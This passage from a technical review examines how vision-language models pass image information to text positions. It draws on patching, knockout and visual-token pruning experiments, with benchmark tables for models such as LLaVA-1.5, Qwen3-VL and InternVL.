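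Neo and colleagues also tested the suggestion by Basu and colleagues that the last visual tokens summarise the image. They blocked the bottom row of visual tokens from attending to all the other visual tokens, and the score stayed at 1.00 whichever layers they blocked. So the language model can name objects without collecting a summary in that row. The block can't rule out a summary that the image encoder had already put there. The test also covered only object naming, whereas Basu and colleagues asked questions that also require outside knowledge.

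### Making the image and the question disagree

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* uses activation patching to test which source determines the answer when both are available. Suppose the model is given an image of a circle and the question "What is the shape of the object in the image?" The researchers first run the same question with an image of a square and save the hidden states at the question positions. They then run the circle image and, in every layer, replace the hidden states at the question positions with the saved ones.

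The visual tokens now contain information about a circle, while the question positions still contain whatever they took from the square. If the model answers "square", the last position relied on the question positions. If it answers "circle", the information came from the visual tokens or from template positions that the researchers had left unchanged.

They did this for three tasks: naming an object, giving the relation between two objects, and locating an object in the picture. For each task they drew 400 pictures of coloured shapes on a 3 × 3 grid, in pairs that differed only in the shape, relation or location. They also used pairs of photographs. For naming, both photographs in a pair suited the same question, such as "What is the person holding?" For the other two tasks, they used the mirror-image pairs described earlier.

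The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B followed the question positions. In the remaining cases, it followed the image.

| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3% |
| Relation between two objects | 98% | 91% |
| Location of one object | 0% | 90% |

Qwen3-VL-4B therefore names objects by the direct route and works out relations by the text-mediated route. Patching one layer at a time showed the same split. For naming, copying the question's hidden states had no effect at any layer, while copying those of the visual tokens still had an effect deep into the model. For relations, the visual tokens mattered first, then the question positions, and finally the last position. Patching three neighbouring layers together gave the same pattern.

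The route for location depended on the pictures. The researchers suggest that the model first has to find the right object among several in a photograph, but doesn't need to search in a drawing with a single shape. They did not test this explanation, and the pairs also differed in how location changed. The drawn shapes could move to any of four places, while the photographs only switched left and right.

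The wording of the prompt can also change the route. When the researchers listed the possible answers ("Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle"), copying the question's hidden states had a substantial effect on naming too. The model named the drawn shapes equally accurately with and without the list, so the change there can't be explained by the task becoming harder. Rephrasing the question without adding options didn't change the preferred route in any of the three tasks.

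This may explain part of the disagreement about LLaVA-1.5, because three of the six question types that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used offer two options. The door question does too. Listing "wood" and "metal" gives the model positions where it can store the result of checking each option against the picture. Running the same GQA questions with and without their options would test this directly, but nobody has done so yet.

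The pattern largely held in other models. InternVL3.5-4B showed the same preferences, though copying the question's hidden states had a weaker effect. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B also showed the same preferences. Their weakest preference was the 8B model's on drawn relations, where 80% of its answers followed the question. LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, used the text-mediated route for location even with drawn shapes.

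These results cover three simple tasks, open models of up to 32 billion parameters and one-word answers. Starting the answer for the model, for example with "The cup is located at the", did not change the routes, but this also tested only a single predicted word. The result for naming objects in photographs is based on only 61 pairs.

The experiment also creates a conflict between the two sources that does not exist in an ordinary run. When the sources agree, the one that loses in the conflict may still make the model slightly more confident, and scores based on probability could miss this effect.

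### Why blocking the direct route costs nothing

*Pathways* reports that Qwen3-VL-4B can still name objects when the direct route is blocked, which suggests that the model doesn't normally rely on that route. With the last position blocked from attending to the visual tokens in every layer, accuracy at naming drawn shapes stayed at 100%, and accuracy on photographs rose by 1.4 points.

To explain this, they tested whether the question positions hold enough information on their own. They gave the model an image of random noise and inserted the question's hidden states from a normal run, again in every layer. The visual tokens now contained nothing useful, but the model still picked the right shape every time. With photographs, it picked the right object in 82% of cases, or 92% when a plain black or white image replaced the noise.

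The question positions therefore receive the object's identity even when the model later reads it from the visual tokens. The model can fall back on the text-mediated route when the direct route is blocked.

The information that the backup uses is present with or without the block. The block acts only on the last position, and the causal mask prevents that position from influencing earlier ones, so the question's hidden states don't change. Only the last position's use of them changes. Part of this change is automatic, because removing the attention weights on the visual tokens raises all the remaining weights, including those on the question.

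When the direct route is blocked, image information may also reach the last position through the template positions, which the researchers never blocked. The noise experiment shows that the question positions can supply the answer, but it doesn't prove that they do so then. Blocking the last position from attending to both the visual tokens and the question at once would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers blocked one connection at a time.

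The direct route is a less reliable backup for the text-mediated one. When the question tokens could not attend to the image, Qwen3-VL-4B lost about 60% of what the image had contributed on relations in photographs, and 18.3 points on location in photographs. The model normally uses the text-mediated route for both tasks.

LLaVA-1.5-7B doesn't fit this account well. Patching again suggested direct reading for naming, but blocking the question positions from the image reduced the model's accuracy on drawn shapes to chance (see the section on knockouts). Blocking the last position from the image lowered it by only half a point. The question positions therefore look essential in the knockouts, although patching showed no role for them in the same task.

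One possible reason is that the model needs information at the question positions that both images in a pair share, such as the presence of a single object. Swapping the hidden states there would leave that information in place, but a knockout removes it. The knockout may also have put the model in a state it can't handle. Running the noise experiment on LLaVA-1.5 would show whether its question positions carry the identity of the shape.

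Backup routes have a precedent in text models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed the output of one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training and so could teach it to develop backups. The compensation in text models is usually partial, whereas Qwen3-VL-4B's naming performance did not drop.

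Some compensation may need no special mechanism. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, examined seven families of text models in ordinary runs. In five of them, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added, and to cancel more when that layer had added more. If a knockout weakens one layer's output, the next layer may therefore have less to cancel, which would hide some of the damage. Patrawala and colleagues did not test models with image input.

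### Use, necessity and sufficiency

The experiments on naming gave different results because they asked different questions. The table lists them for Qwen3-VL-4B and drawn shapes.

| Experiment | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the question's hidden states between two images | Use: which source decides the answer when both are available? | The image, in 100% of cases |
| Block the last position from the visual tokens | Necessity: does the model need this connection? | No, accuracy stays at 100% |
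| Insert the question's normal hidden states into a run with a noise image | Sufficiency: do the question positions hold enough information? | Yes, accuracy is 100% |

In the ordinary run, the visual tokens decide the answer. A researcher who ran only the knockout might wrongly conclude that the last position never reads those tokens, and one who ran only the noise experiment might wrongly conclude that the model normally answers from the question. To find out how a model normally answers the door question, it therefore makes sense to start by swapping hidden states between a run with a wooden door and a run with a metal one, and then to use the other tests to look for backup routes.

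*Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that two experiments with different names can also be the same experiment. It studies questions that a model answers correctly with a clear photograph but incorrectly when the photograph is blurred, noisy or dark. At any layer, the hidden states fall into three blocks: the text before the image (P), the image (I) and everything after the image (T). P is the same in both runs because it cannot attend to the image.

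Suppose a researcher copies the blurred image states into the clear run to test whether the clear ones are necessary. The result is

[P, I_blurred, T_clear]

Copying the clear text states into the blurred run, to test whether they are sufficient, gives the same combination of states. The later layers therefore receive the same input and must produce the same answer, so the two results are not independent evidence.

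This identity holds only if the text block includes every position after the image. In *Pathways*, the template positions and the last position belong to neither the image group nor the question group, so its swaps are not exact mirror images.

Bhutani and colleagues also measured a "redundancy band", the layers in which restoring either the clear image states or the clear text states is enough to recover the answer. Some overlap is expected, because attention copies information without deleting the original. Within the band, both sets of states hold enough information to produce the answer, so the information can't be assigned to only one of them.

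They also compared knockout with patching on the same questions in three models. In the knockout, they blocked all later text from attending to the image from a chosen layer onward, and looked for the depth at which the block stopped having an effect. In the patching, they looked for the depth at which restoring the clear image stopped helping. The two depths were within two layers of each other in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The comparison was inconclusive for Qwen2-VL-7B. In Gemma 4 12B, the depths differed by about four layers on the MMBench benchmark but matched on GQA. The two methods can therefore agree on the depth by which the later text has received the image information it uses, even though a knockout can't identify the route the model normally uses.

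A single run can support two conclusions if the researchers score it in two ways. In the *Pathways* example from the section on knockouts, with a noise image and the question's normal hidden states, the model's first choice on the drawn location task was "center" in 399 of 400 cases. Accuracy among the four accepted answers was still 100%, but the restoration score was only 0.08.

With the noise image and no patch, the model's first choice was "now" every time, so the patch clearly restored some information about location. With the normal image, the model chose "center" in 184 cases, "left" in 108 and "right" in 108. The preference for "center" was therefore partly present already with the normal image, but the patch did not restore the cases in which the model had chosen "left" or "right". When the prompt listed the four answers, the restoration score rose to 0.80.

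For this task, the question positions contain enough information to rank the four directions but not to reproduce the model's normal answer. Whether that is enough depends on how the model will be used. An application that offers fixed choices could rely on the ranking, but a user who reads the model's first word would almost always see "center".

### Template and boundary tokens

A study that considers only the visual tokens, the question and the last position can miss a route that image information takes. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested which text positions receive image information when the question is "What is the main object in the image?" by blocking one position at a time and measuring the effect on the answer's score. The image information went to the last position and to the role tokens, which mark whose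 turn it is in the conversation. No significant amount went to the words of the question.

They suggest that the role tokens and the last position first take up the meaning of the question, and that certain attention heads then bring them the image information that matches it. This agrees with the finding in *Pathways* that the question positions play no part when the model names an object. This account also gives the template positions a larger role than the term "direct route" implies, and explains why blocking only the last position may not stop the flow of image information.

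The words of the prompt matter in other tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that the relevant information gathers mainly at the instruction positions when an instruction tells the model whether to trust the image or a conflicting text. Swapping and blocking the template positions as a separate group would show which case applies.

Image information can also reach the text through the marker at the end of the image. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained on images and text from the start and can generate both, with four models built on existing language models. They blocked all later text from attending either to the end-of-image marker or to the image tokens. The table gives scores on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and on COCO captions.

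| Model | Task | No block | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | VQAv2 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | COCO captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | VQAv2 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | COCO captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | VQAv2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | COCO captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, blocking this marker reduced performance more than blocking all the image tokens. Emu3 relied on the marker for captions, but its VQAv2 score fell more when the researchers blocked the image tokens, so the paper's claim that the marker dominates is too strong for that model. LLaVA-OneVision hardly used the marker. Blocking its image tokens reduced its VQAv2 score to zero, but this probably overstates how much information those tokens supplied, because a working language model can guess some of the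 answers without an image.

Serra and colleagues confirmed the difference by patching. They ran each model on photographs of two kinds of animal with the prompt "This animal is a", then copied the marker's hidden state from one run into the other. The patch changed which animal the model favoured in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision. The marker comes after the image, so it can collect information from every image token before the question begins.

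The route can also change with training. When Serra and colleagues continued training with the marker hidden from the text, the models learned to use other image tokens, and blocking the marker afterwards did much less damage. Ordinary training for the same length of time did not remove their dependence on the marker.

Generating images does not by itself produce this dependence. Janus and VILA-U also generate images, but they started from pretrained language models and behave like LLaVA-OneVision. The researchers think that training from scratch, the goal of producing images and a low-level image encoder all contribute, though they did not vary these factors separately.

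### Two studies of left and right

Two studies of spatial questions appear to support opposite routes. Kang, Chen and colleagues (*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, 2026) used questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" They ran the model on a photograph and on its mirror image, then swapped hidden states between the two runs, one layer at a time. The answer changed when they swapped the visual tokens in early layers or all the text tokens in later layers. Swapping only the words for the objects changed the answer in a narrow range of middle layers.

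This order fits the text-mediated route. Information about the dog's location moves to the word "dog", and later positions then use it to answer. As a control, the researchers changed the colours in the picture instead of mirroring it, but the results were too noisy to help. Their score divides by the change in the answer's probability between the two images, which should be close to zero because recolouring should hardly affect an answer about left and right.

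They then looked for the form in which the word holds the location. They placed many objects in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid and recorded the hidden state at the object's word. For each cell, they computed

Δ(i, j) = average over objects of [h(object, i, j) − h̄(object)]

Here h(object, i, j) is the hidden state when the object is in cell (i, j), and h̄(object) is the average for that object over all 16 cells. Subtracting this average removes most of what is specific to the object and leaves a vector for its location, which the researchers call a spatial ID.

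To test whether these vectors affect the answer, they added the vector for one side to the object's word and subtracted the vector for the other. Across 11 models, this reversed the model's preference between the correct and the opposite answer in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The location vectors clearly have an effect beyond that of random vectors, but the high rate for random vectors shows that the intervention is also disruptive. In one of the steering experiments, the researchers scaled each location vector to five times the length of the hidden state. The result shows that such a vector can change the answer, but the mirror swaps are better evidence that the model normally uses the object's word.

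In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed a model three squares in a row and had it complete "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". In Qwen2-VL-7B, they copied the last position's hidden state into this run from one with other colours and the opposite direction.

Suppose the squares are red, green and blue, and the correct answer is "red". The other run uses a different picture and asks for the square on the right, which is black. Copying the last position's activations from that run before layer 20 did not change the answer. When they were copied in layers 20 to 22, the model answered "blue", the colour on the right in its own picture. From layer 23 onward, it answered "black". The last position therefore receives information about which square to look for before it retrieves the colour.

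The visual tokens also remained important until late in the model. Cui and colleagues swapped the left and right parts of the picture between two runs while keeping the colours the same. Doing this at any layer up to 24 of 28 changed the answer. The swap worked reliably only when it covered whole vertical strips, including the background above and below the squares, because the background tokens also carry information about the order of the objects. A knockout that blocks only the object's patches, like the one Neo and colleagues used, could therefore leave much of the spatial information in place.

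*Pathways* offers a way to reconcile the two studies. Kang and colleagues asked for a relation, which the model computes through the text-mediated route. Cui and colleagues asked for an object's colour and used the relation only to specify the object. Retrieving a colour resembles naming, for which the model uses the direct route. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different pictures and models. Asking both kinds of question about the same pictures would be a cleaner test.

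In one experiment, Cui and colleagues used photographs and relation questions. They strengthened the order information in all visual tokens, which corrected 22% to 38% of the answers that the models had first got wrong, compared with 0% to 19% for changes in random directions. They measured this on failures that they had not used to choose the strength of the change. Both routes begin at the visual tokens, so the improvement doesn't show which one the models used.

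The study also found a backup that replaces a missing source of information, whereas the one in *Pathways* replaces a blocked route to the answer. The researchers removed the image encoder's order information by replacing each square's vectors with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's vectors with those of an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the coloured squares fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the 33% expected by chance. Swapping only the squares' visual tokens now changed the answer in layers 11 to 20, which means the language model had rebuilt some of the order information there.

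Pixtral-12B seems to depend on this rebuilding even in ordinary runs. Swapping whole strips changed its answers only in layers 8 to 17, where the other test found the rebuilt information. It answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly, perhaps because it lacks the stronger signal from the encoder.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping the visual tokens before they entered the language model had no effect, but swapping them from layer 1 onward did. This model also adds image-encoder features to the visual tokens in its first few layers, so features from the original image still reach those tokens after a patch at the input. A researcher who patched only the input could wrongly conclude that the visual tokens don't carry the order of the objects.

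## Removing visual tokens to test how long the model needs them

Researchers also delete visual tokens partway through the model and check whether the answer changes. Most do this to save computation, because an image often takes up several hundred tokens and every layer processes each one. But the results can also help show when the model needs the image. If LLaVA-1.5 still answers "Wood" after all 576 visual tokens are removed at layer 16, the later layers did not need those tokens to produce the answer.

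### Deleting a token or hiding it

Visual-token pruning removes a token from the sequence, whereas a knockout leaves it in place. After pruning, no position can attend to the token in any later layer, and the model stops computing its hidden state.

Deleting every visual token at layer 16 has the same effect on the answer as an attention knockout that blocks all later positions' attention to the image from that layer onward, as long as the remaining tokens keep their original position numbers. This is because, under the causal mask, visual tokens can affect the answer only if later positions attend to them.

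Deleting visual tokens and hiding them from the text have different effects when only some of the tokens are involved. If a researcher deletes the patch on a door handle after layer 2, the visual tokens later in the sequence can no longer take information from it. If the researcher only hides the patch from the text, those tokens can still pick up its information and pass it on.

Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, hid tokens in this second way in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They ranked the visual tokens by the attention they received from the text, averaged over all layers. Hiding the lowest-ranked 90% from the text barely changed performance on three benchmarks, while hiding the top 10% more than halved the score on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about writing in photographs.

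The model may still need the hidden 90% of its visual tokens, because attention could still carry information from them to the visible ones in every layer. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that switching off attention among the visual tokens clearly lowered scores on vision-centred benchmarks. Letting the visual tokens skip the first six layers lowered scores only slightly on general tasks.

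Hiding tokens can also improve the model's answers. Liu, Choi and colleagues observed that visual tokens on relevant objects receive strong attention in a few layers, whereas irrelevant tokens receive irregular attention throughout the model. They therefore ran one extra decoding step to measure these patterns, hid the tokens that looked irrelevant, and let the model answer. The table compares this method with hiding other tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B. V\* tests small details and CountBench tests counting.

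| Tokens hidden from the text | V\* | RealWorldQA | CountBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 55.6 | 47.0 |
| Random | 40.3 | 55.7 | 45.6 |
| Rated irrelevant | 50.3 | 60.5 | 50.1 |
| Rated important | 38.7 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

The method also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score at locating a described object from 86.6 to 88.9. Some visual tokens therefore interfere with the answer. On CountBench, though, hiding the tokens rated "important" lowered the score barely more than hiding random ones. Either the rating misses the tokens that the count depends on, or the information in the hidden tokens reached the text through other visual tokens.

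### Halving the visual tokens after layer 2

Much of the work on pruning starts from FastV, a method that Chen, Zhao and colleagues based on attention statistics in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024). They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 pairs of images and prompts and recorded which parts of the input the generated words attended to. Visual tokens made up 64% of the input, but after the second layer the system prompt received 85% of the attention. On average, a system prompt token received 472 times as much attention as a visual token in those later layers, compared with about twice as much in the first two.

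FastV has two settings, a layer K and a percentage R. After layer K, it ranks the visual tokens by the average attention each receives from all other tokens and deletes the lowest R%. With K = 2 and R = 50%, LLaVA-1.5-13B kept its average score of 73.6 on two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks. Deleting 75% of the tokens lowered the average to 73.0, and deleting 90% lowered it to 65.3.

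The attention statistics alone would be weak grounds for deleting tokens, since a token can receive a large weight and contribute almost no content. Chen and colleagues deleted the first half of LLaVA-1.5-7B's system prompt, a fixed text with no information about the picture. The model's score on Nocaps, a captioning benchmark, fell from 100.3 to 17.5, and it no longer produced valid answers on the question-answering benchmarks. Deleting tokens can therefore break a model even if those tokens held no image information.

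The ranking also contributed little at this level of pruning. Deleting a random half of the visual tokens gave a Nocaps score of 99.5, compared with 100.1 for FastV, and the two methods differed by at most 1.7 points on each of the four benchmarks. This suggests that many of the tokens hold overlapping information.

Chen and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations in one layer as

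4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm

Here n is the number of tokens, d is the length of a hidden state and m is the width of the feed-forward block. The first term covers the matrix multiplications that produce the queries, keys, values and attention output. The second covers the comparisons between positions and the weighted sums, and the third covers the feed-forward block.

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, d is 5,120 and m is 13,824. Suppose the input has 612 tokens, of which 576 are visual. Halving the visual tokens leaves 324 tokens in total. The table shows how many billions of operations one layer performs.

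| Term | 612 tokens | 324 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4nd² | 64.2 | 34.0 |
| 2n²d | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 2ndm | 86.6 | 45.9 |
| Total | 154.6 | 80.9 |

The first two of the 40 layers still process all the tokens, so the average cost per layer is

(2 × 154.6 + 38 × 80.9) / 40 = 84.6

This is 45% less than 154.6, which matches the saving the paper reports. Only the second term grows with the square of the input length, and at this length it makes up less than 3% of the total, so the saving is almost proportional to the number of tokens deleted.

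The time saved depends on the software. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, tested a version of FastV that masks the visual tokens instead of removing them. By their count it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's computation by 37%, but the time per example fell only from 136 to 130 milliseconds.

### Deleting every visual token partway through

In *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) delete all the visual tokens at a middle layer. To choose the layer, they compare the model's output with and without the deletion on 20 examples, starting at layer 5. They pick the first layer at which the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs falls below 0.003.

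In LLaVA-1.5-7B, deleting the visual tokens at layer 16 of 32 hardly changed the scores on six benchmarks. On POPE, which tests object presence, the score was 85.83 without the deletion and 85.96 with it. It was 85.41 when the remaining positions were renumbered to close the gap left by the deleted tokens.

They also ran a control that most pruning studies lack. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's total score on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions on 14 subjects.

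| What the model received | MME score |
|---|---|
| The picture in every layer | 1,866 |
| The picture in the first 16 layers only | 1,872 |
| No picture | 971 |
| A white picture in the first 16 layers only | 845 |

The image raised the score by about 900 points, and removing the visual tokens halfway through the layers lost none of that gain. The model had used the image heavily, but only in the first half of its layers. A white image gave a lower score than no image, so the model had also taken in misleading information by the halfway point. Without the last two rows, the same result could have been mistaken for evidence that the model ignores the image.

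Lin and colleagues conclude that image information has moved to the text tokens by layer 16. Their experiment does not show which text tokens received it, because deleting the visual tokens disrupts neither the direct nor the text-mediated route if the information has already been transferred by then.

Other studies confirm that the last layers seldom need the visual tokens to produce short answers. In *VisiPruner* (2025), discarding all visual tokens from layer 26 onward lowered GQA accuracy only from 61.95% to 61.91%.

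The right layer for deleting the visual tokens depends on the model. In *Towards Lossless Ultimate Vision Token Compression for VLMs*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with this one, which they tuned for several models by looking for the layer that best balanced speed and performance.

| Model | Layers | Deletion layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 24 | 8 | 33% |
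| LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 12 | 43% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 48 | 20 | 42% |

They conclude that larger models need the visual tokens until a later layer. The layer number does rise with model size, but larger models also have more layers, and the relative depth hardly changes from 7 billion to 26 billion parameters. The savings they report also imply layers different from the ones they state for two of the models, 11 for the smallest and 16 for the largest. The relative depth would then fall from 46% in the smallest model to 33% in the largest.

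Model size is also a poor predictor of whether the deletion works. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B both have 28 layers, and both had their visual tokens deleted at layer 12. On RealWorldQA, Qwen2-VL-7B's score went from 65.1 to 64.2, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B's fell from 66.3 to 41.7. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score on POPE also fell, from 89.2 to 51.0.

The knockout results for LLaVA-OneVision suggest a reason. Most of the transfer to the text happens after layer 12 in that model, so deleting the visual tokens at that layer would remove them before most of their information has reached the text. Researchers can use a knockout sweep to find a layer where it is safe to delete visual tokens in their own model.

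### Short answers, long answers and fine detail

A layer where visual tokens can be deleted with little loss on one task can be much too early for another. Qwen2-VL-7B lost almost nothing on RealWorldQA but fell from 93.9 to 10.8 on DocVQA, a test of reading scanned documents, and from 80.8 to 18.1 on ChartQA, which asks about charts. Zheng and colleagues deleted the tokens at a much later layer in InternVL2.5 to prevent such a collapse, but the 8-billion-parameter model still dropped from 79.0 to 60.8 on TextVQA and from 92.0 to 80.6 on DocVQA.

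These tasks need fine detail, but their answers are also often several word pieces long. A model that copies a reference number from a document may have to attend to a different patch for each digit, which it can do only while the visual tokens are available. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, partly separated these two factors by using the same images for different kinds of answer. They deleted all visual tokens at each depth in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models.

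Deleting the visual tokens early did the least harm to single-token multiple-choice answers. Accuracy fell more when the model had to give both the letter and the text of the answer. Captions suffered most, and approached those of the full model only when the visual tokens remained until the later layers. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since a model can guess a letter correctly but not a caption.

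Asking the models to reason in writing did not make up for the missing tokens. When the tokens were deleted very early, the models were correct more often if they answered immediately than if they first wrote a summary, a caption and a chain of reasoning. The caption deteriorated most and the summary least. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) removed the visual tokens partway through the written answer and found a similar difference between tasks. Early removal did more harm on the mathematics and logic benchmarks WeMath and LogicVista than on HallusionBench and MMStar.

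Ghosh and colleagues also asked whether the visual tokens still change in the deeper layers. One of their measures is the entropy

S = −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the visual tokens' hidden states, scaled to add up to 1. S is higher when the hidden states vary in more directions. The researchers also estimated how many dimensions the hidden states occupy and how sharply each token's path turns from one layer to the next. For visual tokens, all three measures changed briefly in the early layers and then stabilized, while for text tokens they kept changing throughout the model.

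These measures describe the visual tokens as a group, so they could stay constant while information about the door moved from one patch to another. They can't show that a particular token has finished changing. A swap test gives more direct evidence. The researchers replaced the visual tokens at one layer with those from an earlier layer and let the model continue. The captions kept nearly the same meaning, even when the two layers were far apart. Swapping the text tokens this way did more damage as the gap grew.

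A swap would also have no effect if later layers never used the visual tokens. For captions, this is probably not the whole explanation, because deleting the tokens in the middle of the model made them worse. The deeper layers therefore seem to need the visual tokens for captions, but an earlier version of those tokens works about as well.

The researchers also fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B after the deletion to reproduce the full model's outputs. Captions recovered substantially at most depths, but answers to ChartQA questions without answer options recovered much less, and never fully after a very early deletion. Some of the loss in an ordinary pruning test must therefore occur because the model has not adapted to working without visual tokens. Because the recovery required retraining, it is not evidence about the route that the original model used.

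Locating an object seems to be an exception to the need for detail, but the evidence is limited. Lin and colleagues tested LISA, a model that marks the region a user describes, and its scores stayed the same when they deleted the visual tokens at layer 16. LISA draws the region with a separate image encoder and decoder, which the deletion leaves untouched. The language model only has to indicate what to mark, so the test provides little evidence about whether it could state coordinates itself without its visual tokens.

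### Choosing which tokens to keep

FastV assumes that text tokens attend most to the visual tokens that matter. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*, found a problem with this assumption in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Because of how the model encodes position, text tokens attend more to visual tokens that are close to them in the sequence. FastV therefore tends to keep tokens from the bottom of the picture, which are closest to the question.

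To test whether the bottom of the picture was more useful, the researchers kept only one quarter of the visual tokens at a time. In the early layers, tokens from the centre gave the best results, although the last quarter received the most attention. The difference shrank after about layer 10.

The language model's attention was also spread too evenly to single out a few important tokens. In the image encoder, the top 20% of patches receive about 80% of the attention from a summary token, whereas the language model's last position spreads its attention over many more patches. Even after the researchers removed the effect of position, ranking tokens by the last position's attention did worse than deleting them at random on some benchmarks, especially POPE.

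Their own method, VisPruner, selects patches before the image reaches the language model. It keeps some patches that receive strong attention in the encoder and adds others that differ from one another. The table shows the average share of its performance that LLaVA-1.5-7B kept across ten benchmarks, along with its POPE scores. With all 576 tokens, the model scored 85.9 on POPE.

| Visual tokens kept | FastV, average | VisPruner, average | FastV, POPE | VisPruner, POPE |
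|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 85.4% | 99.6% | 59.6 | 84.6 |
| 64 | 75.9% | 96.6% | 48.0 | 80.4 |
| 32 | 64.1% | 91.5% | 32.5 | 72.7 |

VisPruner ignores the question, yet it chose tokens better than attention from the question in layer 2 did. The paper's ablation also implies that keeping 64 random tokens would give a score of roughly 75 on POPE, far above FastV's 48.0. FastV's failures may therefore come from which tokens it deletes rather than how many.

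Methods that don't rank tokens by attention can also do worse than random deletion. Zheng and colleagues compared ways of reducing the tokens inside the image encoder of InternVL2.5-8B. Random deletion lowered the average on four benchmarks from 72.8 to 71.6. ToMe, an established method that merges similar tokens, lowered it to 70.3 at a similar level of compression, probably because it disturbs the spatial layout. A pruning experiment therefore needs a random baseline to show that the method has found the important tokens.

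When the tokens are removed also matters. Guo and colleagues compared FastV with their own method, STAR, which deletes 10% of the visual tokens before they enter the language model and most of the rest at layer 14. In the table, both methods end with 29 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 visual tokens. The MME scores here cover only perception questions, so they are lower than those Lin and colleagues report.

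| Deletion | GQA | TextVQA | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 58.3 | 69.6 | 1,492 |
| FastV, after layer 2 | 45.7 | 51.2 | 70.2 | 950 |
| STAR, mostly at layer 14 | 59.5 | 56.8 | 68.9 | 1,512 |

By layer 14, image information has had time to reach the text tokens, so it matters less which visual tokens are kept. Attention is also less biased towards the bottom of the picture there. The comparison changes both factors at once, so it can't show how much each contributes. It does show that pruning the same model to the same number of tokens can cause a large loss in performance at layer 2 and almost none at layer 14.

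Results for the same method can differ greatly between papers. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Guo and colleagues report that FastV still scored 85.1 on POPE with about 95% of the visual tokens removed. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report a score of 51.7 with 94.4% removed. The implementations may differ, so comparing pruning methods within one study is safer.

### Keeping a few tokens after the whole image has been read

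Kaduri and colleagues tested how little stored information InternVL2-76B needs to answer questions about an image it has already processed in full. They gave it an image with the request "describe the image" and kept only the stored states of the request and the small share of visual tokens that received the most attention in each layer. The model then had to answer new yes-or-no questions from this selection, which they call the compressed context, without processing the image again.

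| What the model could use | Tokens | Accuracy on ten MME tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The full image | 1,695 | 84.8% |
| The request and 5% of the visual tokens | 201 | 81.5% |
| The request and 2% of the visual tokens | 151 | 77.2% |
| The request only | 60 | 61.0% |
| 2% of the visual tokens only | 91 | 62.4% |

Chance is 50%, so neither the request nor the 2% of visual tokens helped much alone, but together they recovered most of the performance. The two sources evidently complement each other, as they did in the knockout experiments.

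With 5% of the visual tokens, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 68.3% on questions about position and from 90.4% to 78.9% on landmarks, but rose from 81.7% to 85.0% on counting. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4 only the model's written description of the picture, and it answered 73.2% of the questions correctly. The stored states therefore held information that the description left out, such as the names of celebrities.

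The model had already processed every patch before any tokens were removed, so the remaining tokens may have contained information from the discarded ones. The experiment therefore does not show that 5% of a picture is enough. Deleting 95% of the patches before the first layer would be a much harder test.

### When a harmless deletion says little

Some benchmark scores barely change when a model loses visual information, so an average over several benchmarks can hide the loss. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, FastV's deletion at layer 2 lowered the MME score by more than a third but slightly raised the ScienceQA score. Chen and colleagues report a sharper contrast in LLaVA-1.5-7B. When they deleted a random 90% of the visual tokens before the first layer, the score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, went from 34.8 to 34.7, while the caption score on Nocaps fell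 from 99.8 to 7.0.

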